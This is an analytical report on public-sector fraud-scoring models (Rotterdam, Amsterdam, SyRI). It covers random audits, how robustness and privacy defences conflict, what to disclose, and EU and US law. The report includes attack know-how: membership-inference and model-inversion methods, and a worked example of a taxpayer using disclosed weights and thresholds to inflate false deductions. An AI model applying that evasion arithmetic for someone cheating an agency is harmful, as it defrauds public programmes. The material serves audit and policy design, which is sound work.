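| Random investigations | Plausible range if 21% have the label | Expected number of people under 27 | Chance of missing a group that makes up 1% |
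|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14–30% | 7 | 37% |
| 400 | 17–25% | 28 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 19–24% | 70 | Under 0.01% |

The last column matters most for manipulation. If 1 percent of these recipients, or 291 people, have found a way to lower their scores, 100 random investigations have a 37 percent chance of finding none of them. Combining four years of audits would reduce that chance to 2 percent, but by then the model and the trick may both have changed.

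Replacing some of the cases chosen by score with random audits would miss a modest number of frauds. Rotterdam's evaluation found its model 50 percent better than random selection. If that figure describes how often investigations find fraud, 100 cases chosen by score would uncover about 31 frauds, compared with 21 in a random sample. The number missed would probably be smaller than ten, since the random audits replace the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 cases.

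The burden falls on about 79 people with no fraud or mistake in their files, who may face an interview or even a home visit. Everyone the score didn't select has the same chance of a random audit, whereas most selection rules spread the risk unequally. An agency can make random audits less intrusive, for example by checking documents first and visiting only if they show a discrepancy.

### Where the defences collide

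#### Robust models can leak more

Making a model resistant to manipulation can make membership inference easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six methods of making models robust and found that all six increased the success of membership attacks. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) explains the likely reason. Robust training makes the model's output stable around each training record, but the output is less stable around new records. An attacker can therefore alter a person's record slightly and check how much the output changes. If it changes unusually little, the record was probably in the training data.

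*DeMem* (2024) reports that adding differential privacy can substantially weaken a model's resistance to adversarial inputs. Differential privacy does the most damage to records with a low privacy risk, which the model needs to stay robust.

Two studies from 2026 found a similar conflict in attacks that reconstruct faces from facial-recognition models. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, examined three privacy defences that had made such attacks less successful. For each percentage point by which the attacks' success rate fell, accuracy on adversarial inputs fell by 0.31 to 5.4 points, depending on how much the inputs had been altered. They then trained a model to rely on patterns that people can't see and that small changes disrupt. The attack's success rate fell from 84 to 6.5 percent, but the model became easier to fool.

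Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) showed in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that weak testing was much of the reason adversarially trained models had seemed to leak less than their robustness would predict. Two simple changes to the attack made models with various defences leak 1.16 to 6.59 times as much on one set of faces. The usual software recognised the right person in 43 percent of the images reconstructed from one adversarially trained model, while adversarially trained software did so in 90 percent of the same images.

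The face results probably don't apply to fraud scores, because a fraud model has two classes with thousands of people in each, while the face models had one class per person. The membership results are more relevant, but they come from neural networks, while a system like Rotterdam's uses boosted trees. An agency should run its membership tests before and after adversarial training, and adapt the attacks to the defence as Smith and colleagues did.

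Adversarial training can also undermine checks that rely on counts. If the software adds eleven altered copies of one claimant's record, a leaf with twelve training records may contain only hers. The tester should count people instead of records. A differential privacy guarantee likewise has to cover all the copies, since removing the claimant from the data would remove twelve records.

#### More checks mean more data

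Every outside source an agency uses to verify a claim adds information that someone could steal or infer. Rotterdam's accidental release would have revealed much more if the training data had included bank balances and employers' reports.

An agency can limit the personal data it holds by storing the result of a check instead of the record behind it. For instance, an employer could confirm that a claimant's reported income is correct to within €500 without the model receiving the salary. But a claimant who is wrongly flagged for a mismatch needs to see the employer's figure to dispute the result, so the agency must be able to retrieve that figure when she appeals.

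#### Inputs that nobody can change

Age, country of birth and family background are among the hardest inputs to falsify, so a defence that favours inputs that are hard to change will tend to favour them. The formula used by Tan and colleagues sets p to 1 for a date of birth that the agency takes from an official register, because nobody can profitably falsify it, and the model therefore always uses it. For a self-reported rent, p might be 0.3. Dropping changeable inputs has a similar effect, because the model then relies more on those that remain.

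Relying on characteristics that people can't change can make a score both harder to manipulate and more discriminatory. Age already had the most weight in Rotterdam's model, and the city stopped work on an improved version because of concern about proxies for origin. People also can't improve a score that depends mainly on such characteristics, so it gives them no reason to file more accurate claims.

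Verified financial records are often better because they are hard to falsify and are better evidence of whether a claim is correct. They also create the privacy problem described above, and an agency may have to accept some manipulation to avoid both harms. Before adopting a defence, the agency should score the same recipients with the old and new models and count how many people from each group enter or leave the top 1,000. Random audits can then show whether the newly selected people have more errors in their claims, although at 100 audits a year this may take many years for a small group.

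## Deciding what to disclose

An agency that has tested its model for leaks and manipulation still has to decide what to disclose about it. A list of inputs is far less useful than the model file to someone trying to cheat the system, and it may be all a claimant needs to spot a mistake in her records. The table therefore considers each item separately, although officials often treat disclosure as a single choice between publishing the algorithm and keeping it secret.

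| Item | What an attacker gains | What claimants, courts and auditors gain | Sensible starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and purpose | Almost nothing | They know the model exists and can question its aim | Publish |
| List of inputs | Which facts to change, but not by how much | They can check the data and look for proxies | Publish |
| Weights | Which change lowers the score most | They can see what counted against someone | Publish if people can change few inputs |
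| Threshold | How far the score has to fall | They can judge whether the cut-off is reasonable | Publish the number of people flagged instead |
| Test results | Little, unless a group is tiny | They learn whether the model works and whom it wrongly flags | Publish |
| Model file | Unlimited trials, and perhaps training records | They can run their own tests | Auditors first |
| Training data | People's records | They can see who is missing and how staff labelled cases | Publish a description only |

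A description of the model's purpose should include the outcome it predicts. Rotterdam's "fraud" label also covered honest mistakes, so readers who don't know this could misread the model's success rate. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) points out that people can't manipulate the agency's choice of outcome, so disclosing it gives them no way to cheat.

*Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) argues that disclosing variables and weights isn't enough without information about the training data. Rotterdam's list of inputs, for example, included age but didn't show how few young people were in the training data.

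### How much each item helps a cheat

The fictional taxpayer from the manipulation tests shows what each disclosure adds. The model scores his return as −3 + 0.05 × deductions (% of income) + 1.5 × employer mismatch, and flags every score above 0. He earns €50,000 and claims €20,000 in deductions, half of them false. His employer mistakenly reported €52,000.

If the agency publishes only the two inputs to its risk score, a tax filer who wants to lower his score learns that deductions and a mismatch affect it, which he had probably guessed. He still doesn't know how much in deductions he would have to give up.

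He can work out from the weights that removing the mismatch lowers his score as much as cutting his deductions by 30 percentage points (1.5 / 0.05 = 30). He can remove it by reporting €52,000, which costs him €600 in tax, so he would try that first.

He gains even more from knowing the threshold. Without a mismatch, the model doesn't flag a return until deductions exceed 3 / 0.05 = 60 percent of income. He can therefore report €52,000 and raise his deductions from €20,000 to almost €31,200. He pays the extra €600 but saves nearly €3,360. Full disclosure therefore leads him to cheat more than before.

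The weights are also useful to an honest taxpayer with the same mismatch. He can see from them that his employer's mistake affects his risk score more than anything he could change in his deductions, so he knows to ask the employer to correct it.

A model made of hundreds of decision trees has no simple weight for each input. The nearest equivalent is a chart of how the average score changes with each input, which is a less precise guide for both cheats and honest people.

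### The argument for secrecy

Agencies usually defend secrecy by saying that people would "game the system". That conclusion depends on five premises, most of which come from Cofone and Strandburg:

1. The model relies on indirect signs of what the agency wants to know.
2. The disclosure tells people something new about inputs they can change.
3. Changing those inputs costs less than it gains.
4. The change lowers the score without making the claim or return more correct.
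5. The loss outweighs the benefits of disclosure, and the agency has no better remedy.

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as deliberately changing an algorithm's estimate without changing the characteristic it is supposed to measure. Its example is someone who attaches a fitness tracker to a dog. Fraud models can be gamed this way because they never observe fraud directly, only things that have tended to accompany it.

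**New information about changeable inputs.** Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can rarely falsify a model's data, because most of it comes from other sources. This seems right for Rotterdam, whose inputs came from the city's own files, but it fits tax returns poorly, because taxpayers fill them in. Cofone and Strandburg also note that asking for a piece of information already reveals that it probably counts, so publishing a list of inputs that only repeats the boxes on the form adds little.

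Cofone and Strandburg expect complicated models to be hard to game, because a person would have to understand how the many inputs combine and then change several of them together. That is a good reason to worry less about publishing a list of inputs, but it doesn't apply to someone who has the model file, since the search programs described earlier can find the right combination automatically. Simple models designed to be easy to explain also have less of this protection.

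Disclosing what a model checks can increase compliance, for instance when a taxpayer stops claiming false deductions because he has learned that the model looks for them. Cofone and Strandburg give the similar example of a borrower who starts paying debts on time after learning that it affects her credit score. They also argue, more controversially, that fooling a model can correct its mistakes, for instance when a job applicant changes her name to avoid a biased score. An agency can't count on this, because it can't tell which people the model has misjudged. But it can check, for each input that people can change, whether someone who wanted a lower score would have to lie.

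The best evidence for keeping a scoring formula secret comes from Colombia, where manipulation grew after officials learned the formula. But the Colombian score had a fixed cutoff and relied on answers that nobody had to verify, so the case is weak evidence for keeping a machine-learning fraud score secret.

Economic theory doesn't settle whether an agency should disclose its algorithm. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies broad conditions under which a firm benefits from making its algorithm transparent. Waizmann (2025), in *AI in Action*, finds that a firm does better with an opaque algorithm when the algorithm learns from customers who adapt to it. Both models measure the benefit to a firm, so they leave out the value of an explanation to a claimant the agency has wrongly accused.

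Secrecy also affects people unequally. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that gaming a system takes information, time and money, and that large drug-smuggling operations know more than innocent drivers about where the police stop cars. Ecuador's accountants had their own theory about which companies the tax authority would audit. A secret rule may keep newcomers from cheating, but it leaves experienced cheats with an advantage over honest people who have no adviser.

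Officials may have reasons to overstate the danger of disclosure. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes how worries about gaming and trade secrets can hide self-serving behaviour. (A principal-agent problem arises when someone acting for others, such as an official acting for the public, has different interests from theirs.) One way to test a refusal is to look at what the agency withheld. Knowing a model's error rate doesn't help anyone lower their score, so an agency that withholds its test results needs a reason other than the risk of gaming.

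### The SyRI judgment

SyRI was a Dutch system that linked government files to find people at higher risk of benefit or tax fraud. The law behind it allowed 17 categories of data. When civil rights groups challenged it in court, they described it as a dragnet that used deep learning, while the State said it compared existing records using a simple decision tree.

The Dutch State refused to disclose SyRI's risk model or indicators because citizens could then adjust their conduct. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it therefore couldn't check the State's description of the system. It accepted ministers' statements that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed it. The legislation also didn't require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had produced a risk report on them, although they could keep the report for two years.

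The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2020) took the ruling to mean that the authorities had not shown why the model had to stay hidden. But the ruling concerned SyRI's legislation, so it doesn't oblige every agency to publish its model.

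The State's reason for secrecy, that claimants would adjust their behaviour, was weak even on its own account of SyRI. If the system only compared records that public bodies already held, people would have found many of those records hard to change. The State also gave the court no verifiable information about how SyRI worked. Concern about claimants' behaviour doesn't explain why a judge, or an expert bound to confidentiality, couldn't see the model.

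### What disclosure revealed in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam's model file revealed faults that the official description did not, such as the model's heavy reliance on age. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. It therefore had no such test results to disclose, and outsiders needed the file to run the tests themselves.

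Amsterdam was much more open. In early 2023, Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents, code and data behind a model the city was developing to screen welfare applications. The city complied immediately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model used 15 inputs, none of which stated gender or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

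Amsterdam had tested its first model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. These results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show why an agency should publish more than one measure of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those whose application needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
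| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harsher on Dutch applicants by the last. An agency that published only one measure could choose the one it liked best. If it publishes the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions for each group, readers can calculate all four measures. It should merge very small groups before publishing, because their counts could reveal what happened to particular people.

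Amsterdam then reweighted the training cases, which removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But in a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The pilot led to more investigations but hardly improved how often they found a problem, and the city shelved the model that November.

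Amsterdam's disclosure to journalists is good evidence that an agency can share a great deal with outsiders, but it doesn't rule out that applicants could use such information to game the system. The city shared the material while the model was still in development, and applicants in the pilot probably knew little about it. Amsterdam had also worked hard on fairness, so it had less to fear from scrutiny than most agencies.

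Other agencies have refused much smaller requests. Feathers reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US non-profit, asked agencies about a fraud-scoring product called Fraudcaster. Many never replied. Some released contracts that required the supplier to deliver validation tests, but agencies then resisted handing over the results, calling them proprietary or confidential.

Michigan's automated system, MiDAS, wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, with an error rate of 93 percent. A lawyer who represents some of them told Feathers that he still doesn't know whether he has seen the actual algorithm. A 2021 bill to have an independent expert audit the code never got out of committee.

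For *Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Fraud Analytics*, Tombal and Simonofski (2021) interviewed 21 people involved in detecting tax and social security fraud in Belgium. They found that the authorities don't tell people that data mining flagged them if the investigation then clears them. Officials worry that fraudsters would adapt if they knew more about the process. But the authorities could tell people after an investigation that a model selected them without revealing any weights or thresholds, and this would give wrongly flagged people a chance to correct their data.

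### The law in late 2026

#### Can a model be personal data?

If a model file counts as personal data, an agency needs a legal basis to publish it. In *Algorithms that Remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argued that EU law could treat a model this way if attackers can recover training data from it. They compared such a model to records in which codes replace people's names. Those records remain personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because someone with the key can restore the names. For a model, the key is whatever else an attacker knows about the people in the training data, and the model could count as personal data even if the agency doesn't hold that key.

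On this view, publishing a vulnerable model could be a data breach, and a person might be able to demand that the agency retrain the model without her record. Veale and colleagues also saw problems with their proposal. They called it arbitrary for people's rights to depend on a security flaw, and thought individuals would struggle to prove that a model leaks.

One definition of model inversion covers only attacks that work better on people in the training data than on others, so it would exclude most of the warfarin attack's success.

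The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took a similar position in Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on people's personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting their data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board listed resistance to membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction attacks among the evidence that regulators can consider.

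The French regulator, the CNIL, then advised developers in 2025 to back up a claim of anonymity with attack tests. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for every recipient, because some have no reasonable way to identify anyone. A model file might therefore be anonymous for an auditor with no other records, but personal data once it is on a public website, where a neighbour or former caseworker can download it. The agency can use the tests in the earlier checklist for releasing a model file as part of its legal evidence.

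#### What people can demand under EU law

The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice ruled that a company can't withhold this information just by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

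It is less clear whether this right covers a score that only selects people for investigation. The court in the SyRI case found that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life, but it didn't decide whether SyRI made automated decisions as the GDPR defines them. National laws can also restrict these rights to protect taxation and social security.

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. This covers a model like Amsterdam's and very probably one like Rotterdam's. Some tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending are also high-risk. Models that choose tax returns for audit generally aren't, and under Recital 59, tax authorities' administrative systems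 should not count as high-risk law enforcement tools.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the organisation that uses it clear instructions that state its accuracy and known risks. The article does not require disclosure to the public, and an agency that builds its own model is both provider and user. Other articles are more useful to outsiders because they require agencies to register most high-risk systems in a public database and to tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them, with exceptions for law enforcement.

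Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Without tests like those described in earlier sections, an agency would therefore find it hard to show that it complies.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for benefit systems and others on the same list, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a system that a public authority already uses has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly.

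#### The United States

US law protects the secrecy of tax audit selection much more strongly. Section 6103 of the tax code lets the IRS withhold its standards for choosing returns if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Exemption 7(E) of the Freedom of Information Act also covers law enforcement techniques and guidelines whose release could help people get around the law. Cofone and Strandburg report that judges have let the IRS withhold even people's own DIF scores, because taxpayers might use them to avoid an audit.

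The police have less freedom to keep their reasons secret. Bambauer and Zarsky note that officers must document and explain the suspicion behind every arrest and most stops and searches. Drug couriers could learn from those explanations too, but the suspect's constitutional right to challenge the search comes first.

### Who gets access, and how

**Public release** allows the most scrutiny, but an agency can't undo it. Waiting to release a model until it is out of use helps only if its replacement is very different. Rotterdam kept most of its inputs from one version to the next, so an old model file would have revealed much about the new model. By contrast, the Belgian customs model that Tombal and Simonofski describe produces hundreds of updated selection rules every day, so last year's rules would probably be of little use to a smuggler.

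**Release to vetted auditors** suits the model file and the real records. Auditors can run the same attacks as a hostile outsider on the agency's computers, without taking copies away. The public then has to trust people whom the agency may have chosen and paid. The contract should let the auditors publish their findings without the agency's approval, or a confidentiality clause could keep the faults they find secret.

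**Controlled query access** lets outsiders test the model without having a copy of it. A charity could submit two invented claimants who differ only in sex and compare the results. An attacker could use the same method to infer a real person's hidden attribute, so the agency should accept only invented records, show bands instead of exact scores and limit the number of queries. These limits make small biases harder to find, so outsiders also need some way to run larger tests.

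In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports designed tests of the city's risk-scoring model, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists received results for eight demographic groupings, at three stages of development, before and after the correction for bias. The work took a long time, and the journalists had to trust the city's numbers. The city also couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results differed from those in its own bias report. Saving a fixed copy of the model, the data and the split at each stage would have avoided much of this trouble.

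An agency can combine all three forms of access. It will also have to explain individual scores, and its disclosure plan should cover these explanations because they can leak information too.

### A decision record

This record is for a fictional city welfare office, and all its test results are invented.

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Boosted trees with 60 inputs, trained on 12,000 past investigations. Ranks 30,000 recipients once a year. The office investigates the top 900 and 100 others at random. |
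| Outcome predicted | An overpayment of more than €500, whether deliberate or not. |
| Inputs recipients can change | 9 of 60, all of them on the claim form. |
| Manipulation test | 280 of the 900 had incorrect claims. Benefits advisers who saw only the input list found a profitable way to escape for 6 of them. A search program with the model file found one for 70. |
| Privacy test | A membership attack found 144 of the 12,000 people in the training data at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Chance would give about 12. |
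| Legal position | Treat the model file as personal data. Treat the system as high-risk under the AI Act and meet the duties by 2 December 2027. |
| Publish | Purpose, outcome, all 60 inputs and their sources, number selected, correct and incorrect flags by group, and a description of the training data. |
| Tell each person investigated | Whether the model or chance selected them, the data held about them, the main reasons in broad categories, and how to correct a mistake. This includes people whom the investigation clears. |
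| Auditors only | Model file, weights and individual records, on the office's computers. Auditors may publish their findings. |
| Controlled queries | Registered groups may submit 200 invented records a year and see one of three bands. The office will run larger tests for them and return totals. |
| Don't release | Training records, exact scores of named people, and the score of the last person selected. |
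| Objection considered | The fraud team wanted to keep the nine changeable inputs secret. Rejected, because the claim form already asks for them and the advisers' test found few ways to exploit them. |
| Review | After every retraining, or sooner if random investigations find more incorrect claims than the year before. |
| Responsible | Head of benefits, with written advice from the data protection officer. |
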